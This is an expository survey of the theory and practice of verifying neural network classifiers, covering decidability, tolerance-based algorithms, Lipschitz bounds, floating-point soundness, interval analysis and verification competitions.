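A region with flat sides also contains numbers that encode no tape, such as those whose base-4 digits include a 2. Bournez and colleagues use the fourth coordinate to flag these inputs. It starts at 0, becomes positive when the network reads an invalid digit, and never decreases. The target region requires this coordinate to be 0, so invalid inputs can never count as successes. The network cannot first convert every input into a valid code. The valid codes have gaps between them everywhere, so a continuous function from a connected region into them must be constant, just like a classifier that answers every input.

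Narrow layers therefore do not make verification easy. Networks with one node per layer can be verified in polynomial time, but whether the same holds for two nodes per layer is an open question. Bournez and colleagues expect the problem to be easier for networks that never increase distances, since their construction multiplies distances by 4 at every step of the tape.

Less is known about transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their attention layers use the softmax function, which turns scores s₁, …, sₘ into weights eˢⁱ/(eˢ¹ + … + eˢᵐ). Bournez and colleagues leave softmax and attention to future work. They cite Merrill and Sabharwal's result that transformers gain expressive power as they write out more intermediate steps, which resembles the effect of repetition in narrow networks.

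For inputs of a fixed length and a single pass, we can translate softmax in the same way as the sigmoid, by stating that each weight times the sum of the exponentials equals the corresponding exponential. Exact verification would then be decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true, provided the other layers also use functions definable from exponentials. This translation does not cover the exact form of GELU, a common activation function, because it contains an integral of e^(−t²).

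### Answers within a tolerance

Many of these difficulties disappear if the answer may be slightly wrong in a controlled way. Gao and colleagues consider sentences built from conditions of the form t > 0 or t ≥ 0, where t can be any computable function of the variables. The sentences can combine these conditions with "and", "or", "for all" and "there is", but each variable must range over a closed, bounded interval.

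For a positive rational number δ, the δ-strengthening of a sentence replaces every t > 0 with t > δ and every t ≥ 0 with t ≥ δ, which makes the sentence harder to satisfy. The theorem is that an algorithm can take any such sentence and any δ, and always return one of two correct answers:

- "true": the sentence itself is true.
- "δ-false": the δ-strengthening is false.

Only the first answer is exact. Both can be correct at once, and the algorithm may then return either.

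The proof turns the sentence into a number α. Each condition contributes its value t, "and" becomes the minimum of two values, and "or" becomes the maximum. "For all" becomes the minimum over an interval, and "there is" becomes the maximum. These operations preserve computability because the intervals are compact, so a machine can approximate α with an error below δ/4. It can then give an answer without deciding whether α is exactly zero. If the approximation is at least δ/2, then α is positive and the sentence is true. Otherwise α is below 3δ/4, so the δ-strengthening is false.

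The claim "y < 1" from the earlier example requires 1 − y > 0 for all x in [−1, 3]. Here α, the minimum of 1 − y, is 0, so with δ = 0.01 the algorithm returns "δ-false", meaning that y < 0.99 fails somewhere. It returns the same answer for the true claim "y ≤ 1", because α is again 0.

A second version of the theorem allows error in the "true" answer instead. Its algorithm returns either "false", which is exact, or "δ-true", which means that the sentence becomes true if every condition may fall short by δ. For "y < 1", the algorithm returns "δ-true", since y < 1.01 holds everywhere.

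The first version suits safety claims, because any claim the algorithm calls true is true. Gao, Kong and colleagues (2014), in *δ-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems*, apply this to systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, such as a bouncing ball. They limit the duration and the number of switches, and report either "safe" or "δ-unsafe". "δ-unsafe" means that the system would become unsafe if its description changed slightly, for example if the ball could bounce at any height within δ of the ground. They argue that such a system should be treated as unsafe anyway, since small disturbances are unavoidable in the physical world.

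This argument depends on whether δ matches a realistic disturbance. The tolerance applies to the formula as written, so rewriting the formula can change what the tolerance means. For example, 1 − y > 0 and 100 · (1 − y) > 0 are equivalent, but with δ = 0.01 the strengthened form of the first is y < 0.99 and that of the second is y < 0.9999. A user also has to translate an error in the measured inputs into an error in the scores, which requires knowing how fast the scores can change.

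Together, the tolerance and the bounds on the variables considerably reduce the worst-case complexity. If all the functions in the sentences are computable in polynomial time, as the exponential function and the sine are on bounded intervals, the problem is NP-complete for sentences with only "there is". Without bounds or a tolerance, such sentences are undecidable once they can contain sums, products and sines. Gao and colleagues consider it plausible that bounded sentences without a tolerance are undecidable too, but leave the question open. They also warn that nesting many functions can exponentially increase the computation needed to evaluate them, and a deep network nests one function per layer.

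Bournez and colleagues study the verification of neural networks with a tolerance δ. An algorithm must return "yes" if some output comes within δ of the target region and "no" if every output stays more than 2δ away. In all other cases, it may return either answer. This problem is NP-complete for the common smooth activation functions, even for networks with at most six nodes per layer. So a sigmoid network is about as hard to verify with a tolerance as a ReLU network is to verify exactly.

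The bounds on the variables and on the number of repetitions are both necessary. Let c again be the number that is 2⁻ᵏ if a program halts at step k and 0 if it never halts. The sentence "there is an x with c · x = 1" is true exactly when the program halts, and a small tolerance does not change that, because x may be as large as we like. Bournez and colleagues prove that, with no limit on repetitions, no algorithm can approximate the lowest output of a repeated ReLU network with an error below 1/4.

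### Where one-sided procedures stay silent

A tolerance and a missing answer are closely related. Suppose a user claims that a computable score s is positive on a bounded box, and let m be its minimum there. A one-sided procedure confirms the claim if m > 0, refutes it by finding a point with a negative score if m < 0, and never answers if m = 0.

If m is not zero, replacing s > 0 with s > δ or s > −δ doesn't change whether the claim is true, for any positive δ smaller than |m|. If m = 0, the claim is false with s > δ and true with s > −δ for every positive δ. The procedure therefore gives no answer exactly when an arbitrarily small change to the threshold would change whether the claim is true.

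The table compares the methods on claims about y, whose maximum on [−1, 3] is 1. The last column uses δ = 0.01 and the version in which a "true" answer is exact.

| Claim for all x in [−1, 3] | Case splitting | One-sided procedure | With a tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| y < 1.02 | true | confirmed | true |
| y < 1.004 | true | confirmed | true, or y < 0.994 fails |
| y ≤ 1 | true | no answer | y ≤ 0.99 fails |
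| y < 1 | false | no answer | y < 0.99 fails |
| y < 0.98 | false | refuted | y < 0.97 fails |

We can also turn the tolerance algorithm into a one-sided procedure by running both versions with δ = 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, until one of them gives its exact answer. This procedure runs for ever only when m = 0. If we instead stop at a chosen δ, we know that m lies between −δ and δ, which is more informative than reaching an ordinary time limit.

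This explanation requires access to the scores. For the earlier network with threshold 0.9 and input 3, locallyConstant received only labels and gave no answer over a wide range of radii. If the user instead asks whether the score for label 1 exceeds 0.9 throughout the ball, a one-sided procedure fails to answer only when the radius is exactly the critical value, which is near 0.803.

### Domain theory and sets of possible labels

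Both the one-sided procedures and the tolerance algorithm work by narrowing down what a value could be. Domain theory, which Dana Scott introduced as a model of computation, formalizes this by ordering partial results by how much information they contain. For example, the interval [0.4, 0.5] contains more information than [0, 1]. A function on intervals is Scott-continuous if narrowing the input never widens the output, and the outputs for a shrinking sequence of inputs converge to the output for their limit.

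Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, use this theory to describe classifiers by sets of possible labels. Suppose a classifier assigns label 0 to inputs up to and including 0, and label 1 to inputs above 0. Its tightest robust approximation gives {0} below 0, {1} above 0 and {0, 1} at 0. They prove that every classifier on a box has a tightest robust approximation, and that every robust approximation of a non-constant classifier must give more than one label for some input.

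With two labels, the set {0, 1} gives no more information than ⊥. With three or more, it can be useful because it rules out label 2. A machine could then confirm that a traffic-light classifier never outputs green on a region, even if it cannot choose between red and amber there. No general procedure can confirm this kind of safety claim from the labels alone. But it is an open problem whether a machine can compute the tightest approximation in general, so in practice one has to accept a looser one.

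### Computing Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. It is the smallest number L for which the outputs at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. Suppose the leading score exceeds another by a margin g at some input, and the difference between the two scores has Lipschitz constant L nearby. Then the other score cannot overtake the leading one within distance g/L. For the classifier that uses the sign of s = 3a + 4b − 10, the margin at (1, 1) is 3 and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is 5, so g/L is 0.6, the exact distance found earlier. For a network whose slope varies, g/L is only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Overestimating L makes the guarantee weaker than necessary, but underestimating it can produce a false guarantee.

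Zhou and colleagues compute L from the slopes of the network. ReLU has slope 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, but no single slope at 0, so they use the interval [0, 1] there. Interval arithmetic then bounds the slope of the network over any box of inputs. Their algorithm finds these bounds for each box, discards boxes that cannot contain the largest slope, halves the rest along every dimension, and repeats.

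For the function y, both nodes have slopes in [0, 1] over [−1, 3], so their difference has a slope between −1 and 1, and L lies between 0 and 1. After four rounds of halving, one of the boxes is [0.25, 0.5]. The first node has slope 1 there and the second has slope 0, so L is at least 1. This matches the upper bound, so L = 1.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the bounds are always correct (soundness) and that they converge to the largest slope in the interval description (completeness). For differentiable networks, and for ReLU networks in general position, this limit is the true Lipschitz constant, so a machine can compute it to any accuracy. General position means, roughly, that the surfaces where different nodes switch on or off do not overlap or meet in unusual ways. Almost every choice of weights satisfies this condition, but a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) does not. Its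 output is always 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but at x = 0 the interval calculation gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], and halving the boxes never removes this overestimate.

Zhou and colleagues tested a random network with two inputs, two hidden nodes and two outputs on a box of radius 10⁻⁷ around the point where both nodes switch. Their implementation, which accounts for rounding, found a constant of about 0.3227 for the first output. Three programs based on sound theory but ordinary floating-point arithmetic all returned 0.0411, which is 87% too low. CLEVER, a statistical method that samples points, returned 0.2816. According to the printed weights, the constant is 0.3227 where only the first node is on, 0.2816 where only the second is on, and 0.0411 where both are, so these four programs all missed the steepest piece. The errors disappeared for larger boxes, except in a fifth program,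 whose estimates also differed in general.

Such errors can also occur on a large region. In a study of networks fitted to eleven data points, CLEVER estimated a Lipschitz constant of about 127 at one stage of training, while the validated value was about 2.45. The validated method was needed to tell whether the jump in the estimate was real.

The main limitation is the number of inputs. Halving a box along each of n dimensions produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes, so Zhou and colleagues consider the method practical for up to about ten inputs. They analysed a network for handwritten digits with 784 inputs, and obtained about 0.34815 for a box of radius 0.001, but only because the first calculation was precise enough that no halving was needed. A single round would have produced 2⁷⁸⁴ boxes. The running time grew almost linearly with the number of layers and the number of nodes per layer.

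### What each route assumes

Case splitting gives the strongest result, since it settles even exact ties and produces a counterexample whenever a claim fails. But the user must know every weight as an exact fraction, state the property in linear terms, and limit the number of repetitions. The guarantee also depends on design choices that have little to do with safety. For example, replacing ReLU with a sigmoid may barely change a model's predictions, but it turns a decidable problem into one whose decidability depends on an unproved conjecture.

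The tolerance algorithm is much closer to the model-agnostic approach. It covers every network with computable scores on a bounded region, including transformers with fixed-length inputs, and doesn't rely on a conjecture. It only fails to distinguish claims that are barely true from those that are barely false. For measured inputs, that distinction seems to matter little in practice, so allowing a tolerance is usually the better choice for smooth networks. The user still has to choose δ in meaningful units and accept some false alarms.

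Both approaches need more information than the labels Crook and colleagues work with. Case splitting needs the full network, and the tolerance algorithm needs at least a program for the scores. Neither approach makes a definite answer easy to compute, since even the simplest versions of both problems are NP-complete.

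## From real numbers to deployed models

Every deployed model runs on finitely many bits, so an algorithm can answer any question about the model's labels by trying every input. One can object that this makes the theory of real-valued classifiers irrelevant.

Boche and colleagues prove the main mathematical claim in this objection, that every classification is computable if the inputs are lists of whole numbers from a bounded range. A program can contain a table of all inputs and their labels. A classifier on such a domain can therefore answer everywhere and use several labels. If the model always halts, the verification tasks can be done by testing every point, as for any finite region.

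For a picture of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 grey levels, the table has 256⁷⁸⁴ entries, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸. A machine that had checked 10¹⁸ pictures per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10³⁶. If the program stores each pixel as a 32-bit number between 0 and 1, there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible pictures.

The objection also proves too much, because it would apply equally to the halting problem. A computer with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so a program that receives no further input either halts within 2ⁿ steps or repeats a state and runs forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for every physical computer, but 2ⁿ is far too large in practice for this to help anyone find out whether a program that seems to hang will ever halt.

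Enumeration also answers the question for only one grid of inputs. Take the classifier that gives label 0 below 0.5, label 1 above 0.5, and no answer at 0.5. It labels all of the 256 grey levels 0, 1/255, 2/255, …, 1, because none of them equals 0.5. On the 257 levels 0, 1/256, 2/256, …, 1, it gives no answer at 128/256, which equals 0.5.

The real-number theory describes what all these grids approximate and shows which claims still hold when the precision changes. As the previous section explained, a one-sided procedure with access to the scores can confirm that a score is positive throughout a compact region exactly when its minimum m there is positive. If a model gives a certain label when this score is positive, any implementation whose scores are off by less than m gives the same label at every representable input in the region.

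### What quantization solves

Quantization replaces real numbers with values from a discrete set, such as the multiples of 1/255. Boche and colleagues show that it removes or reduces the failures they found in both classification and learning. Some problems remain if the set is infinite. For example, no machine can decide for every whole number whether it encodes a halting program. Boche and colleagues expect such failures to be rarer than on the real line, but give only an informal argument.

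Converting real values to quantized ones is not computable, because rounding to the nearest whole number jumps at 0.5. This matters little for a sensor, which may return either 0 or 1 for an input of 0.5, much as a soft comparison may return either result.

Boche and colleagues also show that a machine cannot always tell where a quantized problem closely matches the original. Let f be a function on the real numbers that no machine can compute, and let f̂(x) be the value of f at the whole number nearest to x. For every small enough ε, no program can decide for each computable x whether f(x) and f̂(x) differ by less than ε.

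The proposition fails when f itself rounds to the nearest whole number, because f and f̂ are then equal everywhere and a program that always prints "yes" is correct. The conclusion holds for any f that differs from f̂ at some computable number, even if f is computable. For example, if f(x) = x and ε = 0.1, the program would have to decide whether x is within 0.1 of a whole number, and it cannot do so at x = 0.1. Like the theorem on exit flags, the result does not rule out a program that only confirms success.

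The effect of quantizing the inputs is easier to bound for a trained model than for the true classification. Rounding a pixel value in [0, 1] to one of 256 evenly spaced levels moves it by at most 1/510. If the model's score has Lipschitz constant L with respect to the largest pixel difference, rounding changes the score by at most L/510. Nobody has such a bound for the true classification.

### How rounding changes a program's output

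A deployed model quantizes its inputs and also rounds during the calculation. A floating-point number has a sign, a significand and an exponent, and its value is the signed significand times a power of two. The 32-bit format stores 23 bits of the significand, and the 64-bit format stores 52. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0000001 apart, but just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) they are 2 apart. The 32-bit format therefore cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, and the usual rounding rule turns it into 2²⁴.

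If a program computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it gets 0. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic it gets 1, which is correct. The 32-bit program also gets 1 if it computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, so the result depends on the order of the operations as well as the precision.

Suppose a model outputs label 1 when this sum is above 0.5 and label 0 when it is below. The real-valued model provably outputs label 1, but the 32-bit program outputs label 0. Engineers often do not control the order of additions. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts and adds them in parallel, and the order can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs it processes together. The order may also vary from run to run.

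### Soundness in theory and in practice

*No Soundness in the Real World* examines what this means for existing verifiers. A verifier is sound if every claim it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true claim as true. Theoretical soundness concerns the real-valued network, while practical soundness concerns the deployed program. For practical soundness, a claim must hold for every representable input in the region and every output the program can produce in its environment. The environment includes the number format, hardware, software and order of operations.

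Many verifiers account for their own rounding errors, but they do so to bound the real-valued network. Exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, since the result would still be about the real-valued network rather than the deployed one.

A careful verifier can fail on the sum 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴. If it uses 32-bit interval arithmetic and works from left to right, every intermediate result (2, then 2²⁴ + 2, then 2) is representable, so it obtains the interval [2, 2], which is correct for real numbers. But a program that adds in the order 2²⁴ + 1 + 1 − 2²⁴ loses each 1 to rounding and outputs 0.

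The paper proves more generally that if the environment allows every order of addition, then for some order and some input, interval arithmetic gives bounds that miss a possible output. The bounds are safe if the verifier computes the lower bound using an order that produces the lowest output, and the upper bound using an order that produces the highest. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always work, and the paper conjectures that finding an order that does is NP-hard.

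The researchers altered a network that recognises handwritten digits so that its labels depended on the precision or order of the arithmetic. The altered networks classified 98.11% of the test pictures correctly in environments that did not trigger the alteration, and 0.11% in environments that did. On the same GPU with the same software library, one network scored 0.11% when it processed pictures one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten at a time.

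The researchers then ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test pictures. A practically sound verifier should certify none of them, because each picture gets the wrong label in some possible execution. All ten configurations failed on the network that depended on precision and on the hardest of the three that depended on order. All ten were correct on the easiest of these three, and four were correct on the intermediate one, a result the researchers attribute to luck.

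These networks were built to deceive, so the experiments do not measure how often ordinary rounding invalidates a proof. The hardest network did not misbehave in any of the eight environments tested. The results matter most when the person who supplies the model has a motive to hide something. But ordinary models can be affected too. The paper cites other work in which changing the order of operations alone produced adversarial inputs.

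The paper offers no practically sound verifier, and in 2025 its authors knew of none for environments where the order of operations can vary. They expect that such a verifier will need strong assumptions about the environment. If the program always uses the same order, precision and rounding rule, interval arithmetic that follows them exactly is practically sound. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, where one can bound the rounding error in advance.

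A cruder repair would be to widen the verifier's interval at every node by a rounding error bound from standard error analysis. With 32-bit numbers and the usual rounding, the error in a sum of n numbers is at most about (n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. For 784 numbers whose absolute values add up to 100, this is about 0.005. In the example with 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴, the bound is about 6, so the widened interval includes the output 0. The extra width accumulates from layer to layer, so this would only work for claims that hold by a comfortable margin.

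### Reporting "no answer" explicitly

An ordinary program that prints 0 instead of 1 gives no warning. Crook and colleagues describe error tracking that avoids this. One way to track errors is for the classifier to compute with intervals, rounding each lower endpoint down and each upper endpoint up to a representable number, so that the interval always contains the exact result.

For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic, the first step gives the interval [2²⁴, 2²⁴ + 2], and the second gives [0, 2]. This interval contains the threshold 0.5, so the program reports no answer at this precision. It can then repeat the calculation with 64-bit numbers, obtain [1, 1] and print label 1. It still needs a limit at which it stops, in case the exact score equals the threshold.

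With this method, much of what is proved about the real-valued network also holds for the program that runs it. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that the interval for a sum contains the exact value whatever order the program adds the terms in, and the same holds for the other operations in a network if the program rounds outwards. Every label the program prints is therefore the label of the real-valued network. If a verifier has proved that the real-valued network gives label 3 throughout a region, the interval program will either print 3 or report no answer there. The program needs at least twice the arithmetic, and it will give no answer for some inputs, possibly many in a deep network.

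### How interval methods carry out the abstract procedures

Verifiers also use intervals to cover many inputs at once. Interval analysis bounds the classifier's scores on a whole piece of the region in one calculation, whereas the abstract procedure for forallValue collects runs of the classifier until they cover the region.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) defines interval arithmetic one operation at a time. To add two intervals, we add their lower ends together and their upper ends together. To apply max(0, x), we apply it to both ends. If the network uses a value twice, each copy gets the same interval, but the method does not record that the copies are equal, so the final interval can be wider than the network's true range of outputs.

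For example, the function y = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) from the previous section equals 1 everywhere on [1, 3]. Interval analysis gives [1, 3] for the first term and [0, 2] for the second, so it shows only that y lies in [−1, 3], which does not prove that y > 0.5. On a smaller piece [a, b], the lower bound is 1 − (b − a), so the proof succeeds once every piece is shorter than 0.5. Repeatedly halving the region achieves this with eight pieces of length 0.25.

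Bounding, splitting and bounding again is called branch and bound. As the pieces shrink, the intervals approach the true scores, so if the score has a positive minimum on a compact region, finitely many pieces are enough to prove that it is positive throughout. Verifiers usually also search for a counterexample by moving an input step by step in the direction that most reduces the correct label's lead. Together, the two procedures serve the same purpose as fixedValue.

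The method also gives the best reply to the finiteness objection. A single interval calculation can settle a claim about more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ rounded pictures because it treats the pixels as real numbers. Checking that many pictures one by one is infeasible, so verifiers reason about a continuous region even when the model is finite.

Splitting each of 784 pixels in two is also infeasible. More precise methods therefore track how the values depend on each other. They bound each score by linear functions of the inputs, so the two copies of x in the example cancel and give y = 1 on [1, 3] without splitting. They can also split on whether a node is on or off instead of on the inputs.

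### Limits proved for interval analysis

Mirman and colleagues ask whether one could avoid splitting by training networks that suit interval analysis. In their example, the points −2 and 2 on the real line have a negative label and 0 has a positive one. Every input less than 1 away from one of these points should get that point's label. The function 1 − |x| does this, and a network can compute it as 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x).

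On the interval [−r, r], each of the two max terms lies between 0 and r, so interval analysis bounds the output within [1 − 2r, 1]. This proves the positive label only for r below 0.5, although the label holds for every r below 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that for every ReLU network with the required labels, of any size or shape, there is an interval strictly between −1 and 1 on which a single interval calculation fails to prove the positive label.

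The score is continuous, and it is negative just below −1 and positive just above it, so it must be zero at −1. It is zero at 1 for the same reason. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network has the same value at two points, the bounds calculated for some interval strictly between them include that value. Here the value is zero, so the bounds for that interval do not prove that the score is positive.

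Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. Suppose evenly spaced points 2 apart have alternating labels, and we want a proof of robustness at radius α around each, where α is at most 1. If the number of points is at least 2/α + 5, rounded up, no network with one hidden layer that has the value 1 or −1 at each point allows such a proof for all of them. This rules out 9 or more points for α = 0.5, and 25 or more for α = 0.1. Yet there is always a network with one hidden layer that is actually robust at these points.

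These theorems apply to a single interval calculation per region. For 1 − |x|, splitting [−r, r] at 0 gives the bounds [1 − r, 1] on each half and proves the label for every r below 1. The three-point theorem also requires regions that touch, and it relies on the continuity of real-valued networks. It therefore doesn't contradict the earlier result that suitable floating-point networks exist for every ideal robust classifier.

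### How large a network current tools can verify

Researchers compare verifiers every year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Each problem consists of a network, a claim about it and a time limit. In 2025, eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, thirteen tools competed on 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

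The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

The table shows the winner's results on some of the problem sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Settled |
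|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 160 |
| Image classifier for 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 177 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 |

VGG16 was the largest network in the competition, with about 150,000 input values. Some of its 18 claims allow only one pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but the winner settled only 61.5% of their problems, even though each colour value could change by at most 1/255. The number of parameters is therefore a poor predictor of difficulty, which also depends on the type of network, the size of the region and the margin by which the claim holds. The organisers of the transformer set had also removed the problems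 that a simple method could prove, which lowers the success rate.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The competition checks counterexamples by running the network, but it does not check proofs, so a false proof loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample. Few of the transformer problems have known counterexamples, so it is hard to tell whether all 200 proofs are correct. Eight of the thirteen tools in the main track gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

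Rounding also affects the scoring. A tool may find a counterexample that is valid in its own arithmetic but not when the organisers run the network. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that under any such rule, the verdict in borderline cases depends on the implementation.

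Even networks trained to be easy to verify label many more pictures correctly than can be proved robust. One such network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, labels 83.54% of the test pictures correctly. With up to 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN proved that 66.04% keep their correct label under every change of at most 2/255 per colour value. It ran out of time on 6.58% of the pictures, so faster verification could raise the proved share by at most 6.58 percentage points. A network trained for changes of up to 8/255 labels 57.19% correctly, and the proofs for that range cover 35.49%.

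## What such a guarantee covers and what it leaves out

A CIFAR-10 test picture counts as verified only if the network labels it correctly and provably keeps that label under small changes. Without the first condition, a classifier that labels every picture "cat" would score 100%, since its answer stays the same no matter how much the picture is altered. It labels 10% of the pictures correctly, because the ten classes are equally large.

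### Robust but wrong classifiers

This constant classifier passes every robustness check that Crook and colleagues define. constantValue returns 1 on every region, locallyConstant returns 1 for every input and radius, and the classifier has no adversarial examples at any distance. A learner that always returns this classifier also passes robustPoint and SprsOrDns.

A classifier can be robust and wrong without being constant. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" in an accurate classifier's output makes it mislabel cats and dogs but leaves every robustness result unchanged, because the robustness tasks only compare labels with each other. No number of robustness results can therefore distinguish the two classifiers.

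To exclude such models, someone has to specify the correct label for some region. If fixedValue tests for "cat" on a region of cat pictures and for "dog" on a region of dog pictures, the constant classifier fails the second test and the classifier with exchanged labels fails both.

Robustness can extend a correct label from one input to nearby inputs. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a picture "cat" and locallyConstant returns 1 for radius r. Then the classifier labels every picture within r of the original "cat". Whether those pictures all show cats depends on r.

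Crook and colleagues suggest developing a computable measure of a classifier's robustness and using it in training. A learner that maximised this measure alone could return a constant classifier, so training would also have to reward correct labels. Crook and colleagues say that robustness and accuracy conflict to some extent, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) reports that researchers still disagree about this. A classifier can be both accurate and robust at radius r if the true classes are more than 2r apart.

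### Four different claims

People who call a model "verified" may mean any of four claims, which require different knowledge from outside the model.

| Claim | How to state it | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves uniformly near an input | locallyConstant | a metric and a radius |
| It meets a written specification on a region | forallValue, fixedValue or a longer formula | the region and the permitted labels |
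| It agrees with the truth on a region | a comparison with the true classification | a program for the true classification |
| It will do well on future data | a bound on the probability of error | the distribution of future inputs and true labels |

A specification can go beyond the four basic tasks. For example, a bank may require that a higher income never turns an approval into a rejection. This requirement covers all pairs of incomes x and y between 0 and 200,000 euros in which y is at least one euro higher than x. It holds if, for every pair, the classifier rejects x or approves y. A machine can confirm a rejection or an approval by running the classifier, and the pairs form a compact set, so it can confirm the requirement for all of them.

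Suppose the classifier approves incomes above 30,000 euros, rejects those below, and gives no answer at exactly 30,000. It passes, because if x is not below 30,000, then y is above 30,000. The unanswered input doesn't stop the classifier from passing, although it would prevent forallValue from confirming a single label. But a classifier that rejects everyone also passes, so the bank needs further requirements.

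Checking the third claim requires a true classification t in a form that a machine can use. Given a program for t, a machine can confirm that the model agrees with t throughout a compact region, provided that both always give an answer there. Anyone with such a program could usually run it instead of the model, so the comparison is mainly useful when the model replaces a program that is slow or uses too much memory.

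Usually, the only information available about t is a finite list of labelled examples. Many other classifications agree with t on the list and differ from it elsewhere, so no procedure can confirm the third claim from the list alone. If a specification is false, a proof that a model meets it does not show that the model is right.

### Guarantees with a probability

The fourth claim requires a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to each open set of inputs. *On computability and disintegration* (2015) states that, for a large class of represented spaces, a distribution is computable exactly when a machine can find better and better lower bounds for the probability of any open set. For the uniform distribution on [0, 1], the probability of a finite union of intervals is the total length it covers.

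The inputs that a classifier labels n form an open set, so "label n has probability above p" is semidecidable for a computable distribution. A machine searches for intervals or boxes on which the classifier outputs n, computes a lower bound for their combined probability, and stops when the bound exceeds p. *Computability of probability measures and Martin-Lof randomness over metric spaces* (2007) proves that one procedure can do this for every distribution given as input.

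In the earlier example, the classifier gives label 0 to inputs below 0.5 and label 1 to inputs above 0.5. The four runs showed that all inputs from 0 to 0.4125 have label 0, so under the uniform distribution label 0 has a probability of at least 0.4125. More runs can bring this bound as close to 0.5 as one likes.

*Computable Random Variables and Conditioning* (2021) explains why upper bounds are harder to obtain. A machine can approximate an open set only from the inside, so more of the set may still appear. The earlier classifier labels every input 0 once some program halts, so confirming that label 0 has probability below 0.5 would mean confirming that the program never halts.

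Upper bounds on a label's probability are available if the unanswered inputs have probability zero, as the points on a hyperplane do under many common distributions. The probabilities of all labels then add up to 1, so lower bounds for the other labels give an upper bound for this label. On [0, 0.5], the single unanswered input 0.5 prevents forallValue from ever confirming label 0, but under the uniform distribution on that interval, a machine can still confirm that label 0 has a probability above 0.999.

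Bounding the error rate requires a distribution over pairs of an input and its true label. The pairs that the classifier labels correctly form an open set, so "the classifier is correct with probability above p" is semidecidable too. Boche and colleagues consider measuring the set of inputs where a model fails, but don't pursue this because they want a guarantee for each given input. A probability gives no protection against an attacker who chooses the inputs, because even if a model fails on only one input in 10,000, the attacker can search for one of those inputs.

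Nobody has a program for the distribution of future photographs, but a tester can draw random examples instead. If a classifier's true error rate is 1% or more, the chance that it gets 459 independent examples all right is below 1%. Passing this test therefore supports the claim that the error rate is below 1%, with 99% confidence. The same kind of test for an error rate below one in a million takes about 4.6 million examples.

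This is a weaker kind of guarantee, because a bad model can pass by luck, and no finite number of random examples can rule that out. The semidecision procedure above also needs a name of the distribution, and a sample is not one. The test does not cover inputs from a different source. Nolte and colleagues give the example of a hospital whose new X-ray machine can change the format or presentation of the images.

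### Other things people call verified machine learning

Some proofs concern the training program instead of the trained model. One can prove, for example, that the program correctly calculates how the training error changes with each weight. This rules out certain programming mistakes, but if every cat in the training data is labeled a dog, a correct program will learn to label cats as dogs. Crook and colleagues leave a more ambitious question open. Given criteria for the classifiers that training should produce, is there a learner whose classifiers always meet them, and can a machine compute that learner from the criteria?

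Interactive proofs address a different problem, in which a user receives a model from someone they do not trust. A powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim by answering its questions. An honest prover should succeed with high probability, and a dishonest one should almost always fail, whatever it does. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff applied this idea to PAC learning, as *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) recounts. In their version, the verifier should either obtain a function nearly as good as the best one in a hypothesis class or reject.

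Estimating the error rate of a given function is fairly easy, since random test examples are enough. Checking that nothing else in the class does much better is harder. If a company delivers a model with a 20% error rate and says that no model of this type can do better, testing that model alone cannot show whether the claim is true. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes the aim as a protocol in which the verifier needs fewer labelled examples than it would need to learn the class by itself.

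The verifier can include questions it already has answers to when it asks the prover for labels. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) attributes a protocol of this kind to Goldwasser and colleagues. Suppose the verifier already has the answers to a random tenth of its questions, and the prover cannot tell which ones. A prover that lies in 50 answers then has about a 0.5% chance of escaping detection.

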